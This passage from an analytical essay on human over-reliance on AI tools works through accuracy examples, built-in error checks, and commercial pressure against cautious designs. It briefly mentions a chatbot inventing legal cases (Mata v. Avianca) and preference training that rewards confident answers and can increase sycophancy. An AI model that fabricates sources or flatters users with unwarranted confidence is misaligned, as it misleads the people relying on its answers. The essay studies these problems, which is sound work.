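Many designs make people accept fewer of a tool's wrong answers, but also fewer of its right ones. The effect on accuracy then depends on how good the tool is and what people do after rejecting an answer.

Suppose a tool answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. A design change cuts the share of wrong answers that people accept from 80% to 60%, but it also cuts the share of right answers they accept from 95% to 85%. People then reject 6 more wrong answers (12 instead of 6) and accept 7 fewer right ones (59.5 instead of 66.5).

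If people who reject an answer always give a different one of their own, then on a question with one correct answer, anyone who rejects the right answer is wrong. If those who reject a wrong answer find the right one half the time, the design lowers total accuracy from 69.5% (66.5 + 3) to 65.5% (59.5 + 6). The table repeats the calculation for a tool that is right 95% of the time and for two other assumptions about what people do.

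| After rejecting an answer, people… | Tool right 70% of the time | Tool right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Give their own answer, which corrects half of the errors they reject | 69.5% → 65.5% | 90.75% → 81.75% |
| Give their own answer, which corrects all of the errors they reject | 72.5% → 71.5% | 91.25% → 82.75% |
| Check a source that is always right | 76% → 82% | 96% → 97% |

The design lowers accuracy in every case when people fall back on their own answers, and by far more with the better tool. Accuracy rises when they check a reliable source instead, but the checks take time. With the 70% tool, people make 13 extra checks per 100 questions and avoid six errors, or about two checks per error avoided. With the 95% tool, they make 10.5 extra checks to avoid one error.

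People might also reject an answer and do nothing. With the 95% tool, they would give up 9.5 right answers for each wrong one they avoided. This makes sense only if the harm from acting on a wrong answer is more than 9.5 times the benefit of acting on a right one.

Standard measures of reliance can miss these losses. In this example, discrimination improves from about 0.58 to 0.63 on the first section's scale, where 0.5 is chance. The ratio that Bo and colleagues used also improves, from about 1.2 to 1.4. People become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they also become much more willing to reject answers in general, which hurts accuracy when most answers are right. A trial that reports a lower rate of over-reliance should also report final accuracy, measured with a tool about as accurate as the one people will use.

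### Vigilance and built-in protection

Most of the designs above require people to be more vigilant, which is tiring over a long day and interrupts some kinds of work. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly tested ways to reduce over-reliance in tasks where people choose between right and wrong answers, and have paid less attention to writing, where people want to work without interruption.

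Software can make checking easier, catch a larger share of errors, or limit the loss from an error, rather than relying on the user to stay vigilant.

Software could automatically look up every judgment cited in a legal brief and mark the ones it can't find, which would have caught the invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca*. It could also check two medicines against a list of known interactions. Such checks cover only what their designers anticipated. They could miss a real judgment that the brief misdescribes, or a third medicine that the patient forgot to mention.

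Tests work in a similar way for programs and spreadsheets. Someone who asks a chatbot for a formula to add up last month's invoices can first try it on three invoices whose total she knows. If the formula adds up the wrong column, she will usually see at once that the total is wrong. But a formula that passes may still fail on a refund or a blank cell. If the chatbot also writes the tests, they may contain the same mistake about what she wanted.

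Undo limits the damage from an error but doesn't help the user find it. If a chatbot deletes the wrong paragraph, the writer can quickly restore it, provided she notices before sending the document. Undo can't help with irreversible actions, such as swallowing a pill. When an action can't be reversed, software can show a preview or delay the action, although a preview still depends on the user's attention.

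Built-in protection can stop more errors than vigilance. If 50 of a tool's 1,000 answers are wrong, people who accept 60% of wrong answers will let 30 errors through. An automatic check that catches 70% of the errors leaves 15, even if people then accept everything else. The check might make people careless, as critics feared table saw brakes would, but in this example fewer errors would still get through. If the check caught less than 40% of the errors and people stopped looking for the rest, more errors would get through than without it.

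Of the designs in these trials, the maze path that turned blue comes closest to this kind of protection. To colour the path, the software had to detect that the path crossed a wall, so it could equally have withheld the answer or looked for another route. Software that can reliably point out an error to a user could often correct it instead. Warnings are therefore most useful in doubtful cases, where the software has found a possible problem but can't resolve it.

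There is little direct evidence on how much such checks help chatbot users. Belosevic (2025), in *User-Centric Design Paradigms for Trust and Control in Human-LLM-Interactions*, surveyed 60 papers and found several promising tools. One compares the facts in several of a model's answers, and another alerts writers when a model adds new information to their text and helps them look it up. It is often unclear whether people benefit from these tools or ignore them. Belosevic also warns that confidence scores and similar tools can leave non-experts with too much to interpret. The case for built-in protection in chatbots therefore rests far more on reasoning and experience with other software than on trials with users.

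### The commercial pull against friction

Designers call anything that slows a user down "friction", such as a wait or an extra click. Companies have a reason to avoid it, because people tend to prefer tools that sound confident and are quick to use. In Fregosi and colleagues' experiment, people rated the usefulness of advice at 2.48 out of 4 when it was labelled high-confidence and 1.87 when it was labelled low-confidence. Whether the confidence suited the advice made much less difference (2.21 compared with 2.09). A company seeking higher ratings would gain more by making its chatbot sound confident than by making its confidence accurate.

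Other trials had similar results. Bo and colleagues' three designs all made people rate the advice as less helpful. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, first-person hedges reduced people's willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5. Cheng and colleagues' participants said they were more likely to return to the chatbot that agreed with them.

These preferences can make a chatbot overconfident even if nobody at the company intends it, because companies commonly train models on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research showing that raters often prefer confident answers, right or wrong, and that this kind of training can increase sycophancy.

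This evidence shows that companies have an incentive to avoid cautious designs, but it doesn't show how they respond to it. People gave their ratings after short tasks, and none of the trials measured whether they stopped using a more cautious product or paid less for it. Companies also have reasons to be careful, including lawsuits and business customers for whom mistakes are expensive. Some cautious designs may drive away few users, since impersonal hedges didn't make people less willing to use the system.

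A company may also have a good reason to reject friction. In the example above, people who fell back on their own answers became about nine percentage points less accurate with the better tool, and they would have had to wait or click as well. A disclaimer avoids most of these drawbacks and may protect the company if something goes wrong. One participant in *I'm Not Sure, But…* thought the system expressed uncertainty "to absolve it of responsibility".
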